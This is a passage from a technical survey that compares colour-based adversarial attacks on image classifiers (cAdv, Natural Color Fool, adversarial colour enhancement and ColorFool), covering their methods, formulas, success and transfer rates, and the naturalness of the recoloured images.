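cAdv's k-means clustering uses only the a and b values, so it groups pixels of similar colour wherever they are in the image. It puts a person and the wall behind them in the same cluster if both are beige, whereas ColorFool's masks separate them. The following invented numbers show how this affects the averages.

Suppose a face covers 2,000 pixels with an average entropy of 0.5 nats, and a wall of nearly the same colour covers 18,000 pixels with an average of 1.6. Together they form one cluster with an average of 1.49, which may well be among the most uncertain in the picture. The face then gets no hints, even though the network predicted its colour with confidence. The opposite can happen if a grey umbrella covering 2,000 pixels with an entropy of 1.61 shares a cluster with 8,000 pixels of road at 0.33. The cluster's average is 0.59, so the attack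 starts by preserving the umbrella's colour, even though the umbrella was the only part of the cluster that could safely have changed.

A region can also receive no hints by chance. If a face makes up 5% of the area that the hints come from, and cAdv draws the 50 locations uniformly at random, the probability that none of them falls on the face is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 1% of the area, the probability is about 60%.

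When a face has no colour hints, the network uses its own prediction, usually some skin tone, so the face doesn't necessarily turn green. The skin tone may still be wrong for that person, or the face may pick up colour from nearby hints. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the colour a user chose for a pair of jeans spread into the background.

If cAdv averaged the entropy over the region masks of a segmentation network, it would avoid mixing faces and walls, but it would be subject to the mask errors that affect ColorFool. Colour clusters do not have these errors and do not need a second network with a fixed set of 150 classes.

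### The hints can move

cAdv relies on a network trained on natural photographs to produce natural colours, which it does only if the hints are sensible. Zhang and colleagues wanted users to be free to choose unusual colours, and demonstrated this by putting three green hints on an actor's face in a grey photograph. The network coloured the whole face green. When there are no hints nearby, the network colours a face using what it learned about skin in training, but a hint overrides this.

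The hints are also the variables that cAdv optimises. They start at the true colours of the most predictable clusters, but the objective has no penalty for moving away from them. The optimiser can weaken a hint by changing the mask, or add new hints elsewhere, so cAdv does not guarantee that the true colours survive. The gradual updates and the early stop probably keep most hints close to their starting colours, but a picture that needs many iterations to fool the classifier may lose its grey road.

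An attacker could make the protection stricter by freezing the original hints and optimising only the rest of the picture, or by adding a penalty that grows as the hints move. Either change would restrict the possible colourings, so the attack might fail more often.

Even frozen hints would not fix the colours exactly, because the network learns from examples to copy hints and no rule forces it to. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the true colour of every pixel, the output still differed from the original by the equivalent of about 3 levels on the 0–255 scale, compared with about 15 levels without hints. Part of the colour change in a cAdv image therefore comes from removing the colours and guessing them again, rather than from the attack on the classifier.

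### Colour stains, small pictures and opacity

Zhao and colleagues object that cAdv leaves "abnormal color stains", which they found in their own tests and in the examples that Bhattad and colleagues published. Their measurements fit this description. cAdv changed 41% of pixels and their own colour filter changed 43%. The total change, measured by the L2 norm, was about half as large for cAdv (20.5 against 40.6), but its largest change to any single value was 116 levels, against 46 for the filter. cAdv seems to concentrate its changes in small areas, while the filter spreads them out.

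How the colorization network handles conflicting hints may explain the stains. Zhang and colleagues placed a blue hint and a red hint on a plain grey square, and the network produced an irregular seam between the two colours. In an ordinary photograph, colour rarely changes without a change in lightness, so a seam across an evenly lit wall looks like a stain. cAdv can create the same conflict by changing one hint on a wall and leaving its neighbour alone. If this is the cause, Zhao and colleagues may have made the stains worse by choosing k = 8, which puts hints on surfaces that would otherwise have none. Bhattad and colleagues' study with human raters is better evidence of how noticeable such flaws are than either group's selected examples.

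The colorization network's fixed input size of 224 by 224 pixels is a more practical limitation. An attacker may be able to get round it by enlarging the new colours and combining them with the full-size lightness channel, because cAdv changes only the a and b channels, which are fairly smooth. The colours would then fit the outlines less precisely, and the enlarged picture would need testing again, since resizing can undo an attack.

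Zhao and colleagues also criticise cAdv for being opaque, unlike ColorFool and their own filter. The attacker controls the number and position of the starting hints, but a network with millions of weights produces the final colours without an explicit limit. This makes it hard to measure a classifier's general robustness to cAdv. With an Lp bound, a researcher can raise ε step by step and record when the classifier starts to fail. cAdv has no equivalent setting, since giving it fewer hints tends to produce larger colour changes but does not set a maximum.

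## Natural Color Fool and its library of real colour distributions

cAdv relies on a colorization network's guesses about what colours things have. Natural Color Fool, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, looks the colours up. Its library holds colours measured in real photographs, with 20 entries for each of 150 kinds of thing, and the attack recolours a picture by drawing from these entries. Twelve numbers describe the final colour change completely, so it is much easier to inspect than cAdv's.

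### The case for measured colours

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier colour attacks restricted colour changes too much in order to keep images looking natural. ReColorAdv, an attack by Laidlaw and Feizi, limits how far each colour may move. cAdv tries to preserve the colours its network predicts most confidently. ColorFool relies on its inventors' intuition about which regions are sensitive, and Yuan and colleagues object that this varies from person to person. They think these restrictions are why the images rarely fool classifiers other than the one under attack. They slightly overstate how strict cAdv is, since its hints can move during optimisation, but all three attacks do restrict colour in some way.

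Measured colours let an attacker make large changes with some assurance that objects of that kind come in those colours. If ADE20K contains red cars, the attack can turn a blue car red without anyone having to decide whether cars count as sensitive. The library should also cover the red sunsets and autumn trees that ColorFool's fixed ranges exclude, since a large enough collection of photographs will include some of each. It also guides which colours are chosen for walls and furniture, which ColorFool lets take any tint.

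Yuan and colleagues add that people rarely notice a uniform change to a whole picture, while neural networks are vulnerable to certain large-scale patterns. If so, an attacker with freedom to alter the picture would do better to make a large change across all of it than a small or local one. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, which presents an attack based on an image generator, complain that colour attacks in general, including Natural Color Fool, give the attacker too little freedom.

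### Building the library

Yuan and colleagues build the library from the 20,210 labelled photographs in the ADE20K training set. For each of the 150 classes, they collect all the examples and reduce each one to a palette of its main colours. They then sort the palettes into 20 groups by hierarchical clustering, which typically works by repeatedly merging the most similar groups. This grouping method comes from earlier work on recolouring by Afifi and colleagues. The palettes are used only to reduce the computation needed for clustering. From each group, Yuan and colleagues pick one object at random and store its colour distribution, meaning which colours occur in it and how often. The library therefore has 3,000 distributions.

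Yuan and colleagues pick one real object from each group because the group's average might not look natural. Twenty skies picked at random would mostly be blue or grey, but if orange skies form their own group, the library will include one. The library therefore records which colours occur, but largely not how common they are. An orange sky is as likely to come up as an ordinary blue one, which gives the attack more variety. However, a mislabelled object with strange colours can also end up in its own group, and the attack will then draw it 5% of the time.

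Some classes have much less data than others. In the benchmark's class list, *objectInfo150.txt*, sky has 8,265 training examples and grass has 2,423. The smallest class, escalators, has 42, or about two for each group. More importantly for ImageNet, which has many kinds of animal, there is only one "animal" class, with 97 examples, so a golden retriever can get its colours from a cow or a bird. Similarly, bananas share a "food" class of 116 examples with all other food, so a banana can get its colours from any kind of food.

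Other things have no class. Zhou and colleagues report that the 150 classes cover 92.75% of the pixels in ADE20K, but that dataset consists of photographs of rooms, streets and landscapes. An ImageNet close-up of a trombone has no matching class. The segmentation network must still label every pixel, so the trombone gets the colours of whichever class the network assigns it.

### From a draw to a recoloured picture

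To produce one recoloured version of a photograph, the attack goes through these steps:

1. A segmentation network called Swin-T divides the photograph into region masks, and the attack works out what share of the picture each class covers.
2. For each class in the picture, it draws one of the 20 stored distributions at random.
3. It blends the drawn distributions into a single target, weighted by area. If sky covers 60% of the picture, the colours drawn for sky make up 60% of the target.
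4. It converts the picture to Lab and calculates how to stretch and shift its colours so that their average and spread match those of the target.
5. It applies this one calculation to every pixel and converts the result back to red, green and blue.

For a pixel with colour x = (L, a, b), the calculation in step 5 is

x′ = T(x − μ) + ν

where μ is the average colour of the original picture, ν is the average colour of the target, and T is a matrix with three rows and three columns. The nine entries of T and the three of ν are the twelve numbers that the attack chooses. Since T acts on all three channels, lightness changes along with the tints, unlike in ColorFool and cAdv.

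To match the spread of the colours, the attack uses covariance matrices. The covariance matrix of a picture records how much L, a and b each vary, and how closely each pair of them varies together. If A is the covariance matrix of the original and B that of the target, T has to satisfy

T A Tᵀ = B

where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. Many matrices satisfy this equation, and most of them give bad pictures. With a single channel there are two solutions, which stretch the colours by the same factor but with opposite signs. The negative one reverses the colours, as in a photographic negative. With three channels there are infinitely many solutions, because the colours can also rotate.

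Natural Color Fool takes its solution from a 2007 method for grading films, in which an editor wants to give one shot the colours of another. Pitié and Kokaram, in *The Linear Monge-Kantorovitch Linear Colour Mapping for Example-Based Colour Transfer*, choose the matrix that changes the colours least, as measured by the average squared distance that they move. The name refers to a branch of mathematics that looks for the cheapest way to move a pile of material into a new shape. The matrix is

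T = A^(−1/2) (A^(1/2) B A^(1/2))^(1/2) A^(−1/2)

A^(1/2) is the square root of A, the matrix that gives A when multiplied by itself, and A^(−1/2) is the inverse of that root. With a single channel, the formula reduces to the target's standard deviation divided by the original's. If the target's colours are twice as spread out, every colour ends up twice as far from the average as before.

This choice keeps colours in roughly the same positions relative to each other. For instance, the brightest parts of the picture stay brightest, so the result cannot look like a negative. Pitié and Kokaram also compared five colour spaces and got the best pictures overall in Lab, which Yuan and colleagues use.

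Step 4 discards much of the detail in the library. The formula uses only the target's average and covariance matrix, which together contain nine distinct numbers. A sky that is half blue and half orange can have the same nine numbers as a smooth range of colours. The new picture matches these numbers, but it may contain colours that none of the drawn objects had.

### One map for every pixel

The attack uses the region masks to help set the target, but not when it changes the pixels. Fazlija and colleagues write that it colours different image segments according to a realistic distribution, which makes it sound as though each segment gets its own colours. Yuan and colleagues say more cautiously that the mapping "approximately" replaces the colours of each class with those drawn for it, though the approximation can be very poor.

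A picture might have sky in its upper half and grass in its lower half. On the b axis alone, which runs from blue to yellow, every sky pixel might have b = −30 and every grass pixel b = +30. The attack then samples from its library a sunset colour with b = +20 for the sky and a bluish green with b = +10 for the grass.

The original values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 30. The target values have an average of 15 and a standard deviation of 5, so the scale is 5/30, or 1/6. The two regions change as follows:

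- Sky: 15 + (−30)/6 = +10
- Grass: 15 + 30/6 = +20

Each region gets the value the attack drew for the other. The picture has exactly the target's colours in the right proportions, but in the wrong places. The contrast between sky and grass also falls from 60 units to 10.

The negative solution, with a scale of −1/6, would have given the sky +20 and the grass +10, as intended. The Monge-Kantorovich rule excludes this solution because it moves the colours further. So the rule that prevents negatives also stops the attack from reversing two colours when the draw requires it.

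Swaps like this happen only when the drawn colours are in the opposite order to the original ones. If the attack had drawn −20 for the sky and +40 for the grass, the average would be 10, the scale would be 1, and both regions would get their target values. Draws that keep the original order are probably more common, because most skies are bluer than most grass. With more than two regions, keeping the order is not enough, because the map has only two adjustable numbers on each axis, a scale and a shift, and so cannot in general match three targets at once.

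Small regions have the least influence on their own colours. For example, a face might cover 2% of a picture and a wall the rest. The wall has an average b of 5, and the attack draws a yellower wall with an average of 25 and a similar spread. The face has b = 18, and the attack draws skin of the same colour, so ideally the face would not change. But the wall makes up 98% of the target, so the whole picture moves by almost 20 units and the face ends up at about 37, which is distinctly yellow. ColorFool would have left the face unchanged. Natural Color Fool has a class for people, with 20 real distributions, but nothing in the method holds the colours of a person or any other region fixed.

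Using a single map also avoids the visible seams that a badly placed mask causes in ColorFool, because a small mask error only slightly changes the target's weights. Segmentation networks also tend to make their mistakes where they matter least for this method. Zhou and colleagues found that such networks do best on sky, buildings and roads, which fill much of the picture, and worst on small things like trays and glasses.

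Tests with other segmentation networks suggest that the attack is not very sensitive to the masks. Against ResNet-18, its success rate was 92.9% with Swin-T, 91.0% with DeepLabv3+ and 89.9% with OCRNet. But these tests measured only how often the classifier was wrong, and bad masks could affect how the pictures look more than the success rate.

### Choosing the draw and adjusting the matrix

A single random draw often fails to fool a classifier, so the attack makes 50 draws and uses a substitute model to select one. The selection uses the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each label before converting them into probabilities. For each recoloured picture, the attack takes the highest logit of any wrong label and subtracts the logit of the true label. If the true label is "dog" with a logit of 9, and the highest wrong label is "wolf" with 7.5, the result is −1.5. A positive result means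 that the substitute misclassifies the picture. The attack keeps the draw with the highest result.

The attack then adjusts T through what Yuan and colleagues call neighbourhood search. It computes the gradient of the same quantity with respect to the nine entries of T, and moves each entry up or down by about 0.013 in the direction that helps. It repeats this 15 times, so no entry can change by more than 0.2 in total. Each step also takes earlier gradients into account, which keeps the search from changing direction too easily. The average colour ν stays fixed, so the search affects only how the colours spread around it.

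The effect of a 0.2 change depends on the picture. In the example with sky and grass, the scale of 0.167 could become anything from −0.033 to 0.367. The sky could then have a b value between 4 and 16 and the grass between 14 and 26, so the search could just barely undo the swap. In three dimensions, each new channel depends on all three old ones. If a pixel differs from the average by 40 units in L, 10 in a and 30 in b, the search can move each of its channels by up to 0.2 × 80 = 16 units. The adjusted matrix no longer has to follow the Monge-Kantorovich rule, so the guarantee about relative positions no longer holds. Yuan and colleagues compared sample pictures made with and without the search and could see no difference.

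The search can only reach matrices close to its starting point, and a different draw may be a better place to start. The attack therefore runs the whole procedure ten times, with 50 new draws each time, and keeps the image that the substitute model most clearly misclassifies. Yuan and colleagues call this initialization reset. They tried 1 to 20 rounds, and the success rate stopped rising at about ten.

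For each photograph, the attack produces 500 candidates and takes 150 gradient steps. Each candidate needs one run of the substitute model, and each gradient step needs one forward and one backward pass. This is practical on modern hardware. Pan and colleagues measured 10.45 seconds per picture on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 12.18 for ColorFool and 18.67 for cAdv. The 10.45 seconds may not include all the preparation, because Yuan and colleagues' official code prepares the masks and each picture's colour distributions before the attack begins.

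Unlike ColorFool, the published algorithm does not stop early. It runs all ten rounds even if the first draw fools the substitute, and its objective does not reward staying close to the original. Images that are easy to misclassify can therefore be recoloured as strongly as difficult ones. This probably helps transfer, because an image that the substitute misclassifies by a wide margin is more likely to fool another classifier too.

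### How much each part contributes

Yuan and colleagues measured the parts separately on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with Inception-v3 as the substitute model. The table below gives the share of pictures that classifiers got wrong. The right-hand column is the average over eight classifiers the attack did not use, calculated from the individual results.

| Version of the attack | Inception-v3 | Eight other classifiers |
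|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.2% | 11.1% |
| One random draw | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Best of 50 draws | 51.6% | 34.3% |
| Best of 500 draws (resets, no search) | 66.1% | 38.5% |
| Best of 50 draws, then search (no resets) | 70.5% | 40.3% |
| Full attack | 83.8% | 46.8% |

These rates include photographs that Inception-v3 misclassified before the attack, which make up almost a fifth of the total. The full attack caused Inception-v3 to misclassify at least about 80% of the pictures it had originally got right. Inception-v3 is also the hardest to fool of the four convolutional networks that Yuan and colleagues used as substitutes. The attack succeeded on about 93% of pictures on the other three, ResNet-18, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2.

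Together, the search and the resets add 32.2 percentage points on Inception-v3. The search's 15 gradient steps, taken after 50 draws, help more than the resets' 450 extra draws and need much less computation, since one gradient step typically takes about as much as three ordinary runs of the network. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found when they replaced gradients with random draws in their own attack. The search and the resets still complement each other, and the full version outperforms either alone by more than 13 points.

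In the second row, one random draw of colours more than doubles the error rate on the eight classifiers other than Inception-v3, from 11.1% to 26.4%. That increase is over 40% of the one the full attack achieves on them. An attacker with no substitute model could therefore cause a good part of the damage to unseen classifiers without optimisation. Yuan and colleagues conclude from this row that random colours are ineffective, which is fair only for Inception-v3, where one draw raises the error rate by 8 points.

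Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of classes in the library from 0 to 150, with everything else unchanged. With no classes, the target is the original picture's own colours, so T initially changes nothing and only the search can alter the picture. The resulting images fooled ResNet-50 on 14.2% of pictures, compared with 47.6% with the full library. Since ResNet-50 already got 7.5% of the clean pictures wrong, the search alone adds less than 7 percentage points. This is further evidence that most of the attack's power over other classifiers comes from starting with a big change of colour.

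Success rates rose quickly as the library grew to about 30 classes, then levelled off. If Yuan and colleagues added the classes in the standard order, from the largest share of pixels to the smallest, the first 30 included wall, building, sky, floor, tree, road and grass, and covered about 80% of the pixels in ADE20K. Later classes would rarely take up enough of a picture to affect the target much, which would explain the levelling off. "Animal" is number 127 in that order, so success rates would have mostly levelled off before the library contained any animal colours.

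### Gaps in the library

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge one limitation, which is that the library is discrete. Its twenty distributions may not represent all the colours that a kind of thing can have, so they suggest replacing the list with a continuous range. The neighbourhood search already fills some of the gaps by reaching colours between the stored entries, but it cannot change the picture's average colour.

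The gaps matter most in pictures with few classes. A close-up with one class has only 20 possible targets. Fifty random draws will find 18 or 19 of them, so the ten rounds mostly repeat the same targets. With two classes there are 400 combinations, and 500 draws cover about 70% of them. With three there are 8,000, and the draws cover only about 6%. A continuous library would therefore help most with simple pictures, while crowded scenes would benefit more from a better way of searching the existing combinations.

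A continuous library would still allow mismatched light. The attack draws the colours of each class separately, so it can combine an orange evening sky with grass photographed at noon, which are both real but never occur together. The single map partly makes up for its inaccuracy by changing the whole picture together, much as a change in the weather or a camera setting would. It therefore cannot give the sky one kind of light and the grass another.

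This makes it hard to tell why the images look natural, to the extent that they do. Yuan and colleagues credit the realistic colours in the library, but it may be just as important that the map is smooth and changes identical colours in the same way. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations, because removing the library also removes most of the colour change. A better test would use the same map with arbitrary target colours of similar strength and ask people whether the results look less natural.

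## Adversarial colour enhancement and the case for a simple colour curve

Adversarial colour enhancement (ACE) recolours a photograph using only a smooth colour curve, like those in Photoshop and Lightroom. Zhao and colleagues use a classifier's gradients to choose the curve's shape. The basic attack needs no region masks, colorization network or data about what colours things have.

### Hiding an attack among ordinary edits

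People see edited photographs every day, so when a holiday picture has a warm tint or faded shadows, most viewers will assume that someone applied a filter, and few will wonder about the original colours. An attacker who makes only changes of this kind can recolour skin, sky and walls together, without working out which of them are sensitive. ColorFool has to protect a face because it recolours the things around it separately, whereas a filter changes the face along with everything else.

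A curve also avoids some faults of the other attacks. It uses no masks or colour hints, so it leaves no badly placed seams and no stains where two hints conflict. The same curve works on a picture of any size. Anyone can see from the finished curve what the attack did and repeat it in ordinary software.

The curve comes from *Exposure*, a system by Hu, He and colleagues (2017) that retouches photographs automatically and shows the user each edit. They wanted filters that people could understand, worked at any resolution, and had usable gradients. To get the gradients, they replaced the smooth curves of photo software with curves made of straight segments. Their system used the gradients to learn a photographer's style, while ACE uses them to mislead a classifier.

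### How the curve works

The curve takes a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and returns a new one. It divides the range into K equal pieces and gives each piece a weight θ, which determines how steeply the curve rises there. For a value in the k-th piece,

F(x) = θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (K·x − (k − 1))·θₖ

Each weight must lie between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to 1. If they all equal 1/K, the curve is a straight line and the picture stays the same.

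Suppose K is 4 and the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. A value of 0.3 lies in the second piece, which runs from 0.25 to 0.5, so it becomes 0.4 + (4 × 0.3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.44. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, the value rises from about 77 to 112.

No weight is negative, so the curve never falls and cannot produce a photographic negative. Pure black and pure white also keep their values. But a weight of zero flattens a piece of the curve and merges all the shades in it, which could erase the detail in a cloud.

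To choose the weights, the attack solves

minimise over θ: f(F(x)) + λ·Σ(θᵢ − 1/K)²

Here f is the logit of the original label minus the highest logit of any other label, which is Natural Color Fool's measure with the sign reversed. f stops falling once the wrong label leads by a set margin. After that, only the second term, the penalty, can fall, so the attack starts to straighten the curve again.

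With λ = 5, the example curve has a penalty of 5 × (0.15² + 3 × 0.05²) = 0.15, so it is worth using only if it lowers f by more than 0.15. If "dog" has a logit of 9 and "wolf" has 7.5, f starts at 1.5. A curve that closes this gap lowers f by 1.5, far more than the penalty. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the penalty gave unrealistic colours, while setting λ too high weakened the attack.

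Two weaknesses follow from the penalty's formula. One is that the penalty shrinks as K grows, even if the curve stays the same. Splitting each of the four pieces above into 16 gives K = 64 and an identical curve, but the penalty drops from 0.15 to about 0.009. Zhao and colleagues report that more pieces made the attack slightly more successful, and credit the greater freedom to adjust colours. The weaker penalty may also have contributed.

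The penalty also does not depend on the order of the weights. It is 0.2 for both 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35, 0.15, 0.35, 0.15. The first order gives a smooth curve that lifts the middle of the range from 0.5 to 0.7, while the second gives a wavy curve that a photographer would be unlikely to draw.

### One curve or three

The papers are unclear about whether red, green and blue each have their own curve. The 2020 paper says that the attack handles the three channels "in parallel" and counts K weights in total, which suggests a single shared curve. The later journal version by Zhao and colleagues says that the channels are normally "processed independently", and *Fooling Blind Image Quality Assessment by Optimizing a Human-Understandable Color Filter* (Zhao, 2020) uses the same words, though this could also mean applying one curve three times. There are probably three curves, because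 the original filter by Hu and colleagues has a separate one for each channel. With three curves and K = 64, the attack would adjust 192 numbers, compared with twelve for Natural Color Fool and about 150,000 for cAdv.

Using a separate curve for each channel allows colour changes that a shared curve cannot make. If all three channels shared the example curve, a grey with values of 0.3 would become a lighter grey with values of 0.44. A shared curve cannot tint a grey wall or raise an orange's blue value above its red value. If only the red channel follows the example curve and the other two stay straight, the same grey becomes a dull red, with values of about 112, 77 and 77 on the 0–255 scale.

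Curves for red, green and blue don't separate colour from lightness the way Lab does. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a colour space closer to human vision might make the images more acceptable, but they did not try one.

### Success against the attacked classifiers

For their main tests, Zhao and colleagues set K to 64 and λ to 5 and allowed up to 500 steps, stopping earlier if the attack no longer made progress. The attack took about 2 seconds per picture on a single graphics processor when run on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures in batches of 25.

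Adversarial colour enhancement fooled AlexNet on 99.9% of the pictures, VGG-19 on 98.5%, DenseNet-121 on 98.4%, ResNet-50 on 98.3% and Inception-V3 on 93.2%. On Inception-V3, cAdv reached 91.8%, while ReColorAdv reached 79.3% with its usual colour limit and 89.2% with a looser one. Two attacks that change each pixel separately over many steps succeeded on over 99%, but a single-step attack of that kind reached only 78.1%. Restricting the attack to a few curves therefore lowers the success rate only slightly when the gradients are available, though far fewer of the pictures fooled ImageNet classifiers that the attack had not used.

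The gradients matter more as the curve gets finer. When Zhao and colleagues drew the weights at random instead, success fell as the number of pieces K rose. They attribute this to the growing number of combinations to search. Another, simpler reason is probably that many random weights average out. With four pieces, random weights typically move the middle of the range by roughly 37 levels out of 255, but with 64 pieces they move it by only about 9, so most random curves hardly change the picture.

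### Copying the look of a popular filter

The penalty keeps the picture close to the original, which is only one way of making it look acceptable. Zhao and colleagues also tried steering it towards a look that people already like. They apply a filter from Instagram, the photo-sharing app, to the original picture and call the result xₜ. The attack then solves

minimise over θ: f(F(x)) + λ·‖F(x) − xₜ‖²

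The new second term replaces the penalty on the weights and grows as the picture differs more from the filtered version. The attack still starts from the original photograph, so the curve produces the entire change.

In the journal version, Zhao and colleagues test two filters, Nashville and Toaster. The filters alone lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%, respectively. The attack guided towards the same styles lowered it to 8.7% and 8.5%, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy comes from the optimisation rather than the style. A curve can only approximate some styles. It cannot darken only the corners of a picture, because it treats equal values alike wherever they are, and it cannot turn a colour photograph black and white, because that requires mixing the three channels.

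### Giving each region its own curve

The other extension in the 2020 paper brings back region masks. A segmentation network divides the picture, and each region n gets its own mask Mₙ, its own weights θₙ and a number wₙ that sets how strictly the attack must preserve its colours:

minimise over θ: Σₙ [J(F(x·Mₙ; θₙ)) + λ·Σᵢ wₙ(θₙᵢ − 1/K)²], where Σₙ wₙ = 1

J is the classification loss. Read literally, the formula runs the classifier on each region separately, with the rest of the picture blacked out. Zhao and colleagues presumably mean the reassembled picture, since that is what a classifier would receive. The attack can reassemble it by adding the recoloured regions together, because black stays black under every curve.

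Suppose a face has w = 0.9 and a wall has w = 0.1. If both used the K = 4 curve from the earlier example, the face would add 0.135 to the objective and the wall 0.015, so the attack would tend to change the wall more. Unlike ColorFool, though, it can still change the face, and it has no rule about which colours suit a sky or a lawn. The masks only give each region its own curve and set how heavily changes to that curve are penalised.

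Somebody still has to choose the weights, as Zhao and colleagues illustrate with a photograph of a cat on a blanket. A strict limit on the cat and a loose one on the blanket gave a more realistic picture than the reverse, since blankets come in many colours. They give no success rates for this version, so we can't tell from this one suitable picture how often it helps.

### A fixed limit on the curve

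In a longer 2023 journal paper, Zhao and colleagues rename the attack AdvCF, for adversarial colour filter, and replace the penalty with a hard limit. Each weight must stay between 1/K and ε/K. After every step, the attack resets any weight outside this range, and the formula for the curve divides the weights by their sum so that white stays white. With ε = 1, every weight must equal 1/K, so the colours cannot change. With ε = 2 and K = 4, the weights can be 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and dividing them by their sum gives the curve from the earlier example.

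The limit translates directly into a largest possible colour change. The most extreme curve gives every piece below some point the highest weight and every piece above it the lowest. Working through the formula, the largest change to any value is almost exactly

(√ε − 1)/(√ε + 1)

For ε = 4, the maximum change is a third of the full range, or 85 levels. For ε = 16, the setting in most of the ImageNet tests, it is three fifths, enough to take a value from 51 to 204. Because this maximum barely depends on K, the limit also avoids a problem with the penalty, which weakens as the pieces get finer.

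Zhao and colleagues consider this the main advance over other colour attacks, because a researcher can test a classifier systematically by raising ε in steps, which cAdv does not allow. Testing an attack at a single weak setting can make a classifier look more robust than it is. ReColorAdv has a limit, but it applies to pixels while the attack adjusts a grid of colours, and there is an extra term for smoothness, so it is harder to tell which change caused which result.

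In their own tests on Inception-V3, the attack succeeded more often with a larger ε and, at the same ε, with more pieces. The same setting let them train classifiers against one attack strength and test them against others.

The same ε can produce different visible changes in different pictures. In a foggy landscape, where most values lie close together, only a few of the 64 weights have much effect. The 2020 paper acknowledges a related problem, that K is the same for every image, and suggests giving the attack more freedom in the ranges that contain most of a picture's pixels. Unlike the penalty, the limit also does nothing to keep AdvCF's result close to the original within the permitted range.

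### Speed against ColorFool

Processing pictures one at a time, AdvCF took 12 seconds per picture and ColorFool took 40. In batches of 25, AdvCF took only about one second per picture. Reducing K from 64 to 8 cut AdvCF's time per picture by a quarter and lowered its success rate by 15%.

In the 2020 paper, ColorFool fooled Inception-V3 on 64.6% of pictures with 1,000 trials and 65.4% with 1,500. The limit on trials is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Zhao and colleagues found lower success rates than Shamsabadi and colleagues did.

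Unlike ColorFool, AdvCF needs gradients, so an attacker who can only query a classifier would have to run AdvCF on a substitute model or use the random version.

### Protecting photographs from scene recognition

ACE's inventors intended it partly as a way for photographers to protect privacy, which makes the "attacker" the person who took the picture. A program that recognises scenes can infer from photographs posted online that someone was in a hospital or a bedroom. MediaEval, a series of shared research tasks on multimedia, set up a task called Pixel Privacy to find ways of preventing this. Larson, Liu and Zhao helped write the task description, *Pixel privacy* (2018). It lists 60 privacy-sensitive kinds of scene and allows entrants to enhance photographs to make them more appealing.

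That suits a colour curve better than pixel noise, because someone who was going to apply a filter anyway has less to lose from a change of colour. Linardos, Little and McGuinness (2019), in *MediaEval 2019*, used a noise-based attack for the same task and had to limit the harm to the pictures' appeal, for example by keeping the noise away from flat areas and from the parts that people look at.

On the task's 600 photographs, ACE fooled each of three scene classifiers at least 99% of the time when it could use their gradients. But people who post a photograph don't know which program will analyse it, so it matters more whether the image also fools other classifiers. Images made against ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-18 on 30.5% of pictures and AlexNet on 49.0%. The journal version, AdvCF, did better. In the success rates below, each row gives the classifier whose gradients AdvCF used.

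| Images made against | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.8% | 49.0% | 41.5% | 38.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 79.0% | 98.8% | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 63.6% | 98.7% | 51.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.1% | 59.0% | 59.6% | 98.0% |

The two papers may count transfer differently, because the 2020 figures cover only pictures that both classifiers originally gave the same label. Taken at face value, the newer figures mean that a filter protects a photograph from an unknown modern classifier about half the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that scenes are easier to attack than objects because different scenes share many of the same things, which makes classifiers less certain. This overlap also limits the protection, because any change of label counts as a success. A hospital room relabelled as a "hospital" would count, although the new label reveals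 almost as much.

In 2020, the MediaEval task changed to fooling a program that rates image quality, so that companies would be less likely to find good photographs to misuse in advertising. Zhao entered five versions of the filter, which cut the program's accuracy to between 22% and 50%, but the resulting images were unappealing. For each of 20 pictures, seven people each chose the three most attractive of 13 entries. An average entry would have been chosen about 32 times, and Zhao's were chosen between 2 and 7 times. The failures had garish colours, and the version guided by an Instagram filter did not reach the intended style, because lowering the score took priority.

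Zhao's explanation is that quality raters depend more on fine detail than object classifiers do, so a smooth colour change has to be very strong to affect them. The result may not carry over to scene recognition, but it shows that a curve from photo software can produce an ugly picture when the target is hard to fool.

### Skin and walls on the same curve

In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues concede that ACE treats pixels of equal value the same, whatever object they belong to. If a face and the wall behind it are the same beige, the attack cannot change one without the other. The problem also affects objects of different colours, because each curve depends on only one channel. A tan face with red, green and blue values of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.55 has the same green value as a pale blue wall with values of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.85. Raising that value to make the wall turquoise also shifts the face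 towards a sickly yellow.

One defence of the single curve is that every global filter does this and viewers read the result as a colour cast, which is convincing for gentle curves. Hu and colleagues observe that professionals usually make subtle colour adjustments, with curves close to a straight line, and that eight pieces are enough to describe them. AdvCF uses 64 pieces, and at ε = 16 one piece can be sixteen times as steep as its neighbour. Photo software could produce such a curve, but the defence depends on familiarity, and people rarely see pictures edited that way. Raters in the journal paper's user study preferred cAdv's images to AdvCF's about two thirds of the time.

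Zhao and colleagues answer the objection with the regional version, which can bend the wall's curve and leave the face's almost straight. According to *RSFNet* (2023), which presents an automatic retouching system, traditional retouching also adjusts regions separately and then combines the results, so the regional version arguably still imitates ordinary editing. But it depends on accurate masks, as ColorFool does, and on someone's judgement of which regions matter. The journal version keeps a single set of curves for the whole picture and leaves constraints like ColorFool's to future work.

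## Whether people find the recoloured images natural

The inventors of all four attacks expect people to accept their images, but only the cAdv and adversarial colour enhancement teams tested this in user studies comparing the attacks, and they asked raters different questions. A later, more careful study used yet another question and found much worse results for the attacks.

### Edited, implausible or suspicious

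A viewer can object to a recoloured photograph for three reasons. It may look edited. It may look implausible, because something in it has a colour that such things rarely have. Or it may look suspicious, so that someone who sees it on its own, and isn't looking for tampering, wonders what is wrong with it.

Viewers often have one of these objections to an image without having the others. A strong warm filter makes a holiday photograph look edited, but hardly anyone finds it suspicious. A photograph of a dog that has been dyed pink looks implausible even though the photograph is unedited. Viewers may have none of the three objections when ColorFool turns autumn leaves green, but they will probably have all three to a blue banana.

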